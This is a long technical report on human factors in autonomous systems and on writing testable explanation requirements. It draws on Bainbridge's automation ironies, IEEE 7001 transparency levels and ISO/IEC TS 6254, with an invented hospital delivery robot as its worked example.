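# Designing and Testing Explanations of Autonomous Systems: The Human-Factors Skills Engineers Need

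## Background: autonomous systems, their users and human factors

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions itself, with varying degrees of human supervision. Examples include delivery robots, automated vehicles, drones and software agents. Published definitions differ mostly in the role they give people. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama et al., 2022) requires that the system can act "with little or no human supervision", and counts people among its parts, alongside the software and the machines. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), the international standard for robotics terms, treats autonomy as a matter of degree. For a given application, engineers can grade it by the quality of the machine's decisions and by its independence from people. For example, a robot that can cross a building and open the doors itself has more autonomy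 than one that calls for help at every closed door. The standard still includes an operator, the person who starts, monitors and stops the machine.

Human factors is the study of how people perceive, decide and act when they work with technology, and the use of that knowledge in design and testing. *Other Definitions of Human Factors and Ergonomics*, a collection by the field's American professional body, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, includes the US Food and Drug Administration's shorter definition, "the study of how people use technology". In another entry, from 1983, the US National Research Council counts maintenance crews among a system's users, along with operators and consumers. The Transportation Research Board's entry observes that engineers can design roads, signals and vehicles for road users but cannot design the road users themselves. Similarly, a robotics team can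 rewrite its navigation software but has to work with the supervisor's existing eyesight, memory and attention span.

Engineers increasingly have to build autonomous systems that explain what they do. An expert workshop in 2021 named designing and testing these explanations as an engineering skill. People need the explanations for the work that automation leaves to them.

### The work that automation leaves to people

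An autonomous system still needs people to supervise it, take over when it fails, maintain it and investigate accidents. These jobs can be harder than doing the original task by hand. The supervisor has to watch a machine that is nearly always right. The person who takes over has to do so without preparation, when something has already gone wrong, and *Assured Autonomy* (2020), the report of a series of US workshops, warns that the handover can itself add new sources of failure. Systems that learn their behaviour from data also need more maintenance, because someone has to look after the data. Cummings (2023), in *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications*, calls for a new maintenance workforce to check, among other things, whether a model still fits the conditions in which it operates. Many systems do not always do the same thing in the same state, which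 makes it harder for investigators to trace a failure to its cause.

The classic account of why this happens is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper of under five pages by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. Its background was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. According to Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, investigators found that operator errors had contributed to the accident, and managers, designers and regulators responded with calls to remove human operators from such systems. Bainbridge explained why removing them would not work, writing mainly about chemical and power plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

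She argues that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that may come with little support. Designers also make mistakes, and the operator has to deal with those.

Operators of an automatic system nearly always keep two tasks: watching it and taking over from it. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a novice again. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when operators rarely use it. Yet they usually have to take over when the process is already going wrong, which requires more skill than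 usual.

The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to respond to an alarm does not have time to do this.

Studies of vigilance going back to 1950 found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can take over this monitoring, but then somebody must notice when the alarm has failed. Making operators keep a log is a weak remedy, since people can copy down readings without taking them in.

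Bainbridge's most serious point is that a person cannot properly check the computer's decisions. A plant installs a computer because it decides faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria. The person therefore cannot verify in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make these decisions, it is unclear what standard the person should apply. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. She added that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on training.

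One of her remedies is close to a demand for explanation. She argued that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer must use methods and criteria that the person can understand, and work at a speed the person can follow, even when this is technically less efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with the computer cannot retrace its steps to find where the disagreement begins.

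Strauch reviewed Bainbridge's argument after retiring from the US accident investigation board and concluded that the problems she described remained unresolved after more than three decades. He cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected system failures better while controlling a system by hand than while monitoring an automated one. But Bainbridge also cited work by Ephrath and Young in which manual control gave better results on a single simple control loop, while an autopilot gave better results in a busy cockpit simulator. Automation seems to help most when people have too much to do, and the problems Bainbridge described arise more during quiet periods.

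Bainbridge's argument now also applies to software agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews studies that link sustained use of AI to fading skills, reduced vigilance and over-reliance, and describes the evidence as still emerging. It also raises the problem of people who hand a task to an agent before learning to do it themselves. Bainbridge anticipated this problem. She suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

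### A delivery robot in a hospital corridor

The rest of this report uses one invented example. A robot carries medicines and supplies from a hospital's pharmacy to its wards. When it meets an obstacle, its software chooses among three actions: stop and stay put, wait for the way to clear, or take another route. A supervisor in a remote control room, who looks after several robots at once, sees the decision and either accepts or overrides it. The robot is right to wait behind a linen trolley if a porter will move it in a minute and a detour would take longer. It makes a mistake if it waits behind a bed that will be there all afternoon, or stops for a reflection on a polished floor.

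The set-up is close to present practice. In *It's more than a delivery robot*, the manufacturer Aethon advertises a command centre that watches customers' robots around the clock and steps in when necessary, as well as local technicians who come out for repairs. Diligent Robotics has put its Moxi robot into more than 25 US hospitals, according to The Robot Report's *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026). Diligent's chief executive said that hospital hallways are full of fast-moving people, doors and carts, and that the first generation of the robot often had to move conservatively. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) includes staff in its simulation because the robots share corridors and lifts with people and their missions depend on human support.

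Bainbridge's simplest advice for an automated process in trouble was to shut it down, provided that this is easy and cheap. A delivery robot can stop easily, but it creates a new problem if it stops across the doors of a lift or in the path of a bed on its way to surgery. The supervisor therefore has to judge whether stopping is the right decision.

The supervisor is also not the only person whom the decision affects:

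- The nurse is waiting for the delivery and wants to know whether to send someone to the pharmacy instead.
- The patient is walking down the corridor with a drip stand, has had no training and never chose to deal with a robot.
- The maintenance engineer finds eleven unexplained stops in the morning's log and has to decide whether the fault lies in a sensor, the map or the building.
- The investigator arrives weeks later, after a collision, and must reconstruct what the robot registered and what the supervisor saw.

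Ward staff end up operating these machines whether or not it is in their job description. VUMC News told staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that if a robot was in the way, they should press the red button, move the robot, then press the green button to restart it. Staff reactions to the robots depend a good deal on the ward. In *Robots in organizations*, Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008) studied a hospital with an autonomous delivery robot and found that workflow, interruptions and clutter shaped how each unit responded, and that some staff resisted the robot. A health system in Tacoma, Washington, brought in 14 Moxi robots from 2023 and had suspended the programme by 2025. The trade site Nurse.org reported in *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed* that nurses there found the robots annoying and said they got in the way, though administrators also said that the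 finances did not work. Better explanations might have helped if a robot was standing in a corridor for no apparent reason, but they would not have fixed the finances.

### From a reported reason to a timely action

It is tempting to think that the supervisor's problem goes away once the robot displays a reason. Robert Hoffman, a psychologist who studies expertise, described this assumption at the National Academies' 2019 panel on explainable AI. Many researchers, he said, had started from the tacit premise that some statements simply are explanations, and that a user who receives one will understand it and then behave appropriately. That premise skips most of the work. For an explanation to improve what the supervisor does, five things have to hold:

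1. The system reports a reason for its decision.
2. The report is true: it gives what actually caused the decision.
3. The person notices the report and understands it.
4. The person can now tell the system's good decisions from its bad ones.
5. The person acts in time.

A break at any link defeats the purpose, however strong the others are.

The plainest breakdown occurs when a system gives its user no warning. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was not paying attention. Cummings points out that the designers had chosen not to alert the driver when the vision system was struggling to identify a possible threat, and had included no way to detect a distracted driver. She argues that these two decisions led directly to the death. The driver's inattention also mattered, but Bainbridge's half-hour limit on sustained attention suggests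 that a designer should have expected it.

A false explanation can be worse than none. Suppose a delivery robot turns back because its battery is low, but its display reads "corridor blocked" because the software attaches that message to every detour. The supervisor sends a porter to clear an empty corridor, and nobody checks the battery.

People may not read a system's report, even when it is accurate. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with AI agents, observes that a user may keep reviewing and approving an agent's actions while paying only superficial attention to the details that need human judgement. This looks like oversight from the outside because the log shows that the user approved every decision.

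A supervisor can understand a robot's message and still not know how to respond. "Obstacle ahead" accurately explains why a robot stopped, whether for a bed or for a reflection, but it does not help the supervisor decide which stop to override. An explanation has to distinguish such cases to produce calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do.

An accurate explanation can still fail if it takes too long to understand. A supervisor who needs forty seconds to work through a paragraph delays the surgical bed by forty seconds. Mica Endsley developed the standard account of situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what comes next. She told the same panel that operators need to know in real time what the automation is doing and why, what it will do next and whether it can handle the conditions ahead. She said explanation methods are often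 incomplete, too slow for live use and not centred on the user. Researchers can directly measure when operators intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), remote operators watched a simulated robot explore a map and could step in only once. Everyone saw the same recorded run, so any difference in when they stepped in came from the operators.

People can sometimes judge a decision without any reason from the system, which is a fair objection to the whole scheme. The panel's organisers mentioned successful tools that had opaque algorithms but showed users enough of the surrounding context to evaluate the answer themselves. For the delivery robot, a live camera picture of the corridor might be more useful than any sentence. The chain is a test for explanations, and a team may well find that some other display works better.

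### Why developers misjudge their own explanations

Developers are poor judges of whether a display will make sense to its users, because they already know how the system works. A developer who reads "path blocked" remembers that the same message appears when the map is out of date and allows for that, but a supervisor who sees only the message doesn't know to do so.

Psychologists call the general problem the curse of knowledge. People who know something overestimate how many others know it. *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* (Tullis and Feder, 2022) reports four experiments. In the first, 131 students answered 40 trivia questions, learned the correct answers and estimated what percentage of other students would know each one without studying. They repeated this process until they had done it three times, and the researchers compared their estimates with the scores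 of a separate group of 100. By the third round, the students knew far more of the answers, but their average estimate was further from the truth and they were worse at telling which questions other people would find hard.

That second result is more worrying for a design team, because developers who lose track of which parts are difficult will simplify the wrong parts. If they only overrated their users uniformly, they could correct for it by simplifying everything by the same amount. The effects were modest (about a third of a standard deviation or less), and trivia questions are very different from robot displays, so the experiment shows the direction of the error but is weak evidence of its size among engineers.

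Testing a message on colleagues is not enough either, because engineers may understand a message that users on the ward would misread. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), a user study of machine-learning explanations, found that participants with a technical background interpreted what an explanation stated more accurately than other participants did. People with less education were more likely to misread it.

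Some researchers think this has skewed the whole field. *Explainable AI* (2017) argued that most AI researchers were building explanatory agents for themselves instead of for the intended users. It based that judgement on what it called a light scan of the literature. Six years later, Cummings similarly concluded, also without a careful count, that most efforts to make AI output interpretable were for experts and very few were for the people who use the systems.

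Trying harder may not help developers correct for what they know. In earlier studies that Tullis and Feder review, neither warning people about the bias nor telling them to take the other person's perspective reduced it, and rewards for ignoring their own knowledge failed in a study of accounting decisions. In Tullis and Feder's own experiments, getting people to rely less on what they knew did not make their estimates more accurate. Tullis and Feder concluded that the main problem is a lack of good cues about what other people know. For the delivery robot, this is a reason to put the display in front of supervisors and nurses early and watch what they do with it.

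## What an explanation is and who needs one

An explanation is information that helps a particular person understand some aspect of a system's behaviour in a given context. Anyone testing whether a robot's display explains anything needs a more exact definition. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares several earlier definitions and separates an explanation into parts, including the thing explained, the recipient, the context and the goal.

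When the delivery robot waits behind a linen trolley, the thing explained is its decision to wait. The recipient is the supervisor, the context is a control room with several other robots on the screen, and the goal is to let the supervisor accept or override the decision within a few seconds. A nurse who asks about the same wait wants to know whether the medicine will arrive in time and hardly cares about the trolley, while an investigator who asks three weeks later wants the sensor readings.

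Leue and colleagues describe the recipient as a typical member of a target group, with the knowledge and abilities that people in the group usually have. Engineers therefore design for a typical night-shift supervisor rather than one named person. Some people with an interest in the robot may never be recipients. The patient with the drip stand, for example, may want no explanation as long as the robot keeps out of the way.

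An explanation can also come from a different system than the one it explains. In an example from Leue and colleagues, a man tries to get a coffee from a smart machine and gives up. Later, an app on his phone tells him that the machine was still cleaning itself. Similarly, if a delivery robot has no display, a tablet on the ward could explain its actions before, during or after they happen.

### Producing understanding or contributing to it

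The earlier definitions disagree about how much an explanation has to achieve. According to Leue and colleagues, Köhl and colleagues count information as an explanation only if it makes any typical member of the target group understand the relevant aspect of the matter, whereas Chazette and colleagues require only that it contribute to the recipient's understanding.

Suppose the supervisor's screen shows "Waiting for trolley". Every supervisor who reads this learns something, but none can tell whether waiting is better than a detour. The message is an explanation by Chazette's definition but not by Köhl's, at least if the relevant aspect is why the robot didn't take a detour. Now suppose the team adds "detour would take four minutes longer". Nine supervisors out of ten understand, and the tenth thinks the robot has broken down. The longer message still doesn't meet Köhl's definition, unless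 the team can show that the tenth supervisor lacks knowledge that supervisors normally have.

Köhl's definition makes developers responsible for what someone else understands, which they only partly control. Under Chazette's definition, an explanation has to be a helpful step, but almost any relevant fact qualifies, including facts that leave the supervisor unable to decide. Leue and colleagues prefer Chazette's wording because one piece of information rarely settles a matter. People usually ask, get an answer and ask again. That pattern seems right for a maintenance engineer going through the morning's log, but a supervisor with a surgical bed stuck behind the robot may have time for only one message.

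Leue and colleagues' final definition is even stricter. It requires "provably correct" information that "measurably contributes" to understanding. "Measurably" is useful because it means the team must compare what people understand with and without the explanation, although the definition sets no minimum improvement. "Provably correct" is harder to satisfy. The robot's software may be able to prove that it waited because its camera system reported a trolley, but it cannot prove that there was a trolley. Leue and colleagues accept that a model of a system's surroundings is always somewhat idealised. They also concede that something can be an explanation without meeting either condition, so their final wording is better read as a definition of a good explanation. They checked it against two invented traffic scenarios, not a working product.

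### Transparency, interpretability and justification

Two standards bodies have also defined these terms, and their definitions differ. One is the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), whose standard IEEE 7001 covers the transparency of autonomous systems. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe the draft, which they helped to write, in *IEEE P7001*. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of the behaviour, and in a form meaningful to that stakeholder. Explainability is the part of transparency accessible to non-experts, so a safety certifier's file of test records contributes to transparency but not to explainability.

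The international standards organisations ISO and IEC distinguish explainability from transparency differently. Their technical specification TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) defines explainability as a property that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for an AI system's behaviour. That audience can consist of experts. Transparency is a separate property, which means that the relevant stakeholders receive appropriate information about the system, such as its limitations or the source of its data. A hospital that asks for an "explainable" robot could therefore get different things from two suppliers who each follow a published definition.

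The meaning of "interpretability" is even less settled. Leue and colleagues use it for a system's ability to provide meaning in terms that a person can understand. ISO/IEC treat "explainability" and "interpretability" as labels for the same field, but define an interpretation as what a person has after understanding a reason. People can reach an interpretation without receiving an explanation, as when a supervisor sees a bed across the corridor on the live camera and understands why the robot stopped.

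TS 6254 also distinguishes a rationale from a justification. A rationale is the information on which the system based its decision. A justification is information that would be sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not the system used it. In the earlier example, the robot turned back because its battery was low. If a trolley really had been blocking the corridor ahead, the low battery would still be the rationale, and the blocked corridor would be only a justification, because it was reason enough to turn back but wasn't what the robot based its decision on. ISO/IEC count a clear statement of either as an explanation.

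### Why this and not that

People who ask why something happened often have an alternative in mind. Tim Miller, a computer scientist, argued in a 2019 review of social-science research that people naturally ask contrastive questions, such as "Why did you do this rather than that?" *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) builds on this argument and adds that people often leave the "rather than" part unspoken.

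The unspoken part determines which answer is useful. A supervisor who asks why the robot waited may mean any of these:

- Why did it wait rather than take another route? The detour would have added four minutes, and porters usually move a trolley within one.
- Why did it wait rather than drive past? The gap was 60 centimetres wide, and the robot needs 80.
- Why did it wait rather than stop and call for help? The obstacle was on wheels, so somebody was likely to move it.

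All three answers are true, but each is useless to someone who meant a different question. "A trolley was in the way" is also true, but it is a reason for both waiting and rerouting, so it doesn't explain the choice between them.

An answer can miss the contrast in a question. For example, Winikoff and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a three-day itinerary for Wellington, then asked why it had not recommended a particular gelato café. It replied with four reasons to go there.

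Winikoff and colleagues list several other types of question, partly drawn from a question bank that Liao and colleagues prepared for interviews with 20 design practitioners at IBM. For the delivery robot, they might look like this:

| Type | Question for the robot | A useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | Why did you wait? | A trolley was blocking the corridor and was likely to move soon. |
| Why not? | Why didn't you use the east corridor? | It would have added four minutes. |
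| What if? | What would you do if the trolley stayed there? | Take the east corridor after two minutes. |
| How to be? | What would have to change for you to drive past? | The gap would have to be 20 centimetres wider. |
| How to still be? | What could change without affecting your decision? | The detour could be two minutes shorter. |

The "how to be" question deserves attention because a passing nurse can act on the answer by pushing the trolley 20 centimetres to the side.

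These questions place different demands on the software. Answering "why?" requires a record of the reason for the chosen action. Answering "why not?" also requires a record of the rejected options and how the software scored each one. Answering "what if?" requires the software to run its decision procedure on a situation that has not occurred. If the route planner discards the rejected routes, even a better display cannot show them, so the team has to decide which questions the system should answer before designing the log.

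### Three hard cases

#### A complete log that nobody can read

The robot logs every sensor reading and internal variable forty times a second. By Köhl's and Chazette's definitions, the log is not an explanation for the supervisor, who cannot learn anything from it in the time available. Under the IEEE draft, it isn't transparent to the supervisor either, because it isn't in a form the supervisor can understand. An investigator with the right software may still get a full explanation from it.

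The IEEE draft's working group disagreed about this problem. Some members doubted that a log was enough without context. Others worried that a system that supplied context would add its own interpretation, which could introduce errors or bias. Both concerns are reasonable, and a robot can keep the raw log for the investigator while showing the supervisor a summary. Winikoff and colleagues describe a robot that serves coffee and logs what it did and why. Its explanations are reliable because they come straight from the planner, but the developers have to assemble each one by hand. That may be acceptable after an accident, but it doesn't help a supervisor during a delivery.

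#### A true reason that the listener cannot use

The robot stops because its position has become too uncertain, and the ward tablet shows "position uncertainty above limit". The message is true and the nurse understands the words well enough, but the nurse wanted to know whether to send someone to the pharmacy. The message is an explanation by Chazette's definition because it contributes to an understanding of the stop. It arguably meets Köhl's definition too, if the relevant aspect is the cause of the stop. It fails only under a definition that includes the recipient's goal, such as that of Leue and colleagues. "Delivery delayed by at least ten minutes" would be a better explanation for the nurse, even though it describes the cause less well.

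#### A convincing false reason

In the earlier example, the robot turns back because of its battery while a trolley happens to be blocking the corridor. Its display wrongly gives the trolley as the reason. The supervisor believes this, has a porter move the trolley and expects the robot to carry on, but the robot goes to its charger.

The IEEE draft requires information that is neither false nor deceptive, so it excludes this message, as does the final definition by Leue and colleagues. Köhl's and Chazette's definitions do not mention truth. A person who is wrong about the cause has arguably not understood anything, but a team that measures understanding by asking "is it clear to you why the robot turned back?" will record a success. Under TS 6254, the message could pass as a justification.

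For design work, it is simplest to treat an explanation's truth as a separate property, called faithfulness, and to test it separately from comprehension. Engineers can test comprehension by asking people questions, but they have to examine the software to check faithfulness. Supervisors' satisfaction with an explanation doesn't show that the robot turned back because of a trolley.

### IEEE 7001 and its levels

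IEEE 7001 puts these ideas in a form that engineers can specify and assessors can check. IEEE (2022) published the final standard, IEEE 7001-2021, in March 2022, and it is free to download. It covers physical systems such as care robots and automated vehicles as well as software such as chatbots, with particular attention to systems that could cause harm. Its general principle is that people should always be able to understand "why and how the system behaved the way it did".

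The standard distinguishes five groups of stakeholders, because the same information will not serve all of them:

- Users need a simple way to find out what the system is doing and why.
- The general public and bystanders need to recognise a machine as a machine and to know what data it collects about them.
- Safety certifiers need evidence of how the manufacturer checked the system.
- Accident investigators need to trace what happened inside and around it.
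- Lawyers and expert witnesses need to interpret the investigators' findings, and may also want records of how the company manages quality and ethical risk.

Each group has its own scale from 0, for no transparency, to 5. The working group set level 1 at what a well-designed system of the time would already offer, or could easily add. It deliberately placed some of the higher levels beyond current practice. Winfield and colleagues published shortened versions of two of the draft's scales, as they apply to robots:

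| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's movements |
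| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function that answers in text or speech | The log in an established standard format, with high-level decisions added |
| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The investigators' levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also has everything in the levels below it. The users' levels can be provided separately, so a designer can offer a "why?" function without an interactive manual.

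The final standard fills the gap in the users' column. According to Winikoff and colleagues, who worked from the final text, level 5 now means continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context. Level 1 covers general information about how the system works, including the data it uses where relevant, and level 2 makes that information interactive. Levels 3 and 4 remain the "why?" and "what if?" functions, and the five groups also remain. A team writing a contract should take its wording from the final text, since the draft is only a guide to the approach.

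For investigators, the step from level 3 to level 4 matters more than the table suggests. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes driverless cars with simple data recorders, from which investigators could learn what had gone wrong but not why. A hospital's investigator would have much the same problem with a log that recorded decisions without the reasons for them.

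Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a robot that comes with only a suitable manual would comply. Winfield and colleagues warn that saying only that a system complies would be misleading, and recommend that suppliers report the level for each group.

### A specification for the delivery robot

Before or during design, engineers can use the standard to write a System Transparency Specification, which sets out the levels a product must reach. They can also use it to write a System Transparency Assessment, which records the levels an existing product reaches and the evidence for each.

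Winfield and colleagues illustrate an assessment with RoboTED, a fictional robot teddy bear. It reaches levels 1 and 2 for users because it has a manual for parents and an interactive online guide. Their example specification, for a fictional vacuum cleaner for hospitals and care homes, leaves out the "why?" and "what if?" functions because the machine has only a few behaviours and can signal them with lights and sounds. The specification includes this reason, which is good practice because otherwise nobody can tell later whether the team rejected a feature or forgot it.

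The delivery robot also has few actions, but its supervisor has to judge whether it chose the right one, and a flashing light will not help with that. A short specification might look like this, using the levels in the draft:

| Group | Level | What the team must supply | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users: supervisors and ward staff | 1, 3 and 4 | A manual, plus answers to "why?" and "what if?" in the control room | Supervisors accept or override decisions. Hands-on training replaces the interactive manual. |
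| Public: patients and visitors | 1 and 2 | An obviously mechanical design, visible markings for the cameras, and a public notice about stored data | Patients did not choose to meet the robot and have had no training. |
| Safety certifiers | 3 | A description of the system, records of its validation and a simulation of the robot | The robot shares corridors with frail people. |
| Accident investigators | 4 | A standard-format log of inputs, commands, movements, decisions and reasons | Any dispute is likely to turn on why the robot stopped or moved. |
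| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | Certified quality management and an ethical risk assessment | The hospital can ask for more if the risk assessment finds serious hazards. |

Filling in the table shows that the maintenance engineer with eleven unexplained stops does not fit neatly into any group. The draft mentions maintainers mainly as people who will apply the standard, although the vacuum cleaner's user manual covers maintenance. In practice, the engineer will need the investigators' log. The published table for investigators also leaves out what appeared on the supervisor's screen. The team should add this to the log, because an investigator must know it to judge whether the supervisor acted reasonably.

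People also move between the groups. Winikoff and colleagues cite interviews by Hoffman and colleagues, who found that people adopt the viewpoints of different roles at different times. A nurse walking past the robot is a bystander, but becomes a user by pressing the red button to push it aside. Because people change roles, Winikoff and colleagues did not divide their scoresheet by stakeholder. A specification still needs some division, because someone has to decide which explanations each group gets, but the nurse should be able to find out why the robot is blocking a door without logging in as a "user".

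### Whether anyone understands the answer

IEEE 7001 has an obvious weakness as a guide to explanation because, in the draft, the assessor tests only whether the required property is "demonstrably present". A robot that answers every "why did you just do that?" with "obstacle ahead" has a working "why?" function, and its answers are true if there was an obstacle each time. It can reach level 3 even if its answers have never helped a supervisor make a better decision. The draft's definition of transparency requires a form that is meaningful to the stakeholder, but an assessor can't establish this by checking that a function exists.

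Winikoff and colleagues found other omissions in the final standard. One appendix uses an AI system for medical diagnosis as an example and specifies that clinicians should have interactive information about how the system works and answers to "why?" and "what if?" questions. It does not specify how to tell whether an explanation matches the system's actual reasons, whether the system should indicate its confidence, or whether clinicians can ask contrastive questions. The scoresheet that Winikoff and colleagues propose covers all three, but it too is mainly a list of features, and only they had used it when they published it.

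*IEEE P7001* describes several of the standard's limits. The working group sometimes could not foresee what people would want transparency for, which made it hard to decide what to require or how to measure compliance. The definitions had to apply to every kind of autonomous system and still allow a yes-or-no answer about whether a system complied. The group also knew of research in which explanations had made people over-confident in a model. The standard gives no detailed advice on how to build the features it requires, and in 2021 the techniques for answering "why?" and "what if?" questions from non-experts were not ready for general use.

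That last difficulty has changed since, because a language model can now produce a fluent answer to almost any question about its own behaviour. When Winikoff and colleagues assessed ChatGPT as a travel adviser, it could answer a wider range of questions than they had expected, but they found no information on any steps taken to ensure that the answers reflected its actual reasons. Testing whether a system has a "why?" function is therefore much easier to pass than when the working group wrote the test, and a buyer learns less from a pass.

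Some researchers suspect that standards will favour easily checked features for institutional reasons as well. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023), an analysis of the EU's AI Act, argues that industry's influence on standards bodies will probably lead them to emphasise transparency for compliance over transparency that empowers users. This is a prediction about standards bodies in general, not a finding about the IEEE group, whose draft went beyond existing industry practice. The paper recommends that researchers measure the effects of explanation tools with human participants from different stakeholder groups.

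Researchers have begun to build measures based on how people see a robot. Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots*, developed a questionnaire in English, German and Italian on how transparent a robot seems, including how explainable and predictable people find it. This is closer to what matters than a list of functions, but it still measures perception, so the supervisor who believed in the blocked corridor might have given that robot a high score.

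A presence test is still worth doing because it takes little effort, needs no participants, and catches omissions that no user study can repair later. If the robot keeps no log, an investigator cannot recover one after the collision. However, a presence test does not show whether people understand the robot, which requires a separate test with supervisors and nurses.

### What ISO/IEC TS 6254 adds

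TS 6254, published in September 2025, is mainly a catalogue of methods for explaining AI systems and machine-learning models. It also provides a way to describe an audience and its needs, including its expertise and how complete and deep the explanation should be. Unlike IEEE 7001, it has no scale of levels. The delivery robot's team could use IEEE 7001 to decide that supervisors need answers to "why?" questions, then use TS 6254 to choose between a sentence, a picture and an interactive tool, and to find a technique that suits the robot's software.

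It also covers explainability at every stage of a system's life, from the first idea to retirement. ISO/IEC list evaluation of the explanation component separately under verification and validation, so the team has to plan checks of the explanations as well as checks of how the robot drives.

TS 6254 is more permissive about faithfulness than IEEE 7001. It notes that several factors may lead to the same decision, and that an explanation for an end user can pick out those the person can control. Such an explanation may favour comprehension over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. For the nurse, "please move the trolley" is a sensible choice from a longer list of causes. But the same permission could cover the robot with the low battery, so a team that relies on it should require that every reason displayed actually affected the decision.

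ISO/IEC also devote an annex to how explanations can go wrong. Its headings in a March 2025 draft include confirmation bias, over-interpretation, excessive persuasion and information overload. All of these problems can occur even when a robot has every function in the IEEE tables.

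## Writing explanation requirements that can be tested

A requirement is a statement of what a product must do, and engineers write it so that somebody can later check whether the product does it. "The robot shall be explainable" can't be checked this way because it doesn't define "explainable", so two competent testers could examine the same robot and reach opposite verdicts. One might pass the robot because it shows a message on the screen for every stop, while the other might fail it because a nurse can't tell from the message when the medicine will arrive.

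Choosing levels from IEEE 7001 helps only partly, since a robot can have a "why?" function that gives useless answers. Winikoff and colleagues wrote their scoresheet because they found existing standards too high-level to specify requirements for explainability. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) write in *From Quality Properties to Practice* that an explainability requirement has to state who needs the explanation, in which context, in what form, in how much detail, and how someone will verify it. A supervisor who has to act also needs the explanation in time. The requirement should therefore specify the recipient, the trigger, the content, the form, the time limit and the acceptance criterion, which is the result that counts as a pass.

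All six depend on what the explanation is for. *Interpretability requirements*, Ward's guidance from a safety programme at the University of York, contrasts two kinds of project. One must explain accidents afterwards for legal reasons. The other cannot permit an accident at all, so it may put more weight on predicting what the system will do. The delivery robot's investigator needs to explain accidents, while its supervisor's purpose is closer to prediction.

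### Rewriting a vague requirement

Suppose the hospital's contract reads "The robot shall explain its decisions clearly." The team could repair this one step at a time:

1. Recipient: the robot shall explain its decisions clearly *to a trained supervisor in the control room*. Nurses and maintenance engineers now need requirements of their own.
2. Trigger: it shall do so *whenever it decides to wait behind an obstacle*. Without a trigger, a robot that explained one decision a day might pass. Stops and detours get separate requirements.
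3. Content: it shall show *the type of obstacle, the expected wait and the extra time the best detour would take*. This replaces "explain clearly", and it lets the supervisor compare waiting with rerouting.
4. Form: it shall show this *in one line of text beside the live camera picture, without a click*.
5. Time limit: the line shall appear *within one second of the decision*.
6. Acceptance criterion: *twelve supervisors each judge 20 recorded waits, ten of them mistaken. Together they must accept at least 80% of the correct waits and override at least 90% of the mistaken ones, each within ten seconds.*

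A tester can now check the requirement by counting supervisors' judgements, 120 of correct waits and 120 of mistaken ones. The robot passes if supervisors accept the wait in at least 96 of the correct cases and override it in time in at least 108 of the mistaken cases.

The criterion has two thresholds because a supervisor could meet a single threshold of 90% correct decisions without reading the text. If only two of the 20 waits were mistaken, a supervisor who accepted every one would score exactly 90%. The team should also run the test with the camera picture alone. If supervisors do just as well without the line of text, the text did not help them, even though the robot passed.

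The numbers here are invented, and a real team would have to justify its own. The ten seconds might be based on how soon a waiting robot begins to hold up a bed. The override threshold is higher because accepting a bad wait can leave medicine in a corridor all afternoon, while overriding a good one usually wastes a few minutes.

The test with supervisors doesn't show whether the message is true, so engineers also need a requirement for that. For instance, they could require that the three values on the screen be the ones the route planner used, which a tester can check against the log.

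Obaidi and colleagues warn that an underspecified requirement leads to inconsistent solutions, while an overspecified one can be infeasible or too restrictive. If the robot's software can't estimate how long a trolley will stay, nobody can meet the third step as written. The fourth step rules out an icon, which might work better than text, so it makes sense to leave the form open until supervisors have tried a prototype.

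### Finding out what people need explained

The rewritten requirement assumes that supervisors want to know about the detour. Asking them may not settle this, because people tend to accept any explanation they are offered. Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues (2025) call this the "why-not mentality" in *Identifying Explanation Needs*, using a term from earlier work by Droste and colleagues. Saying yes seems to have no downside, but explanations can cause stress and add to mental load when the system is in use. A supervisor who says yes to a dozen messages in a meeting may get a screen that is too crowded to use.

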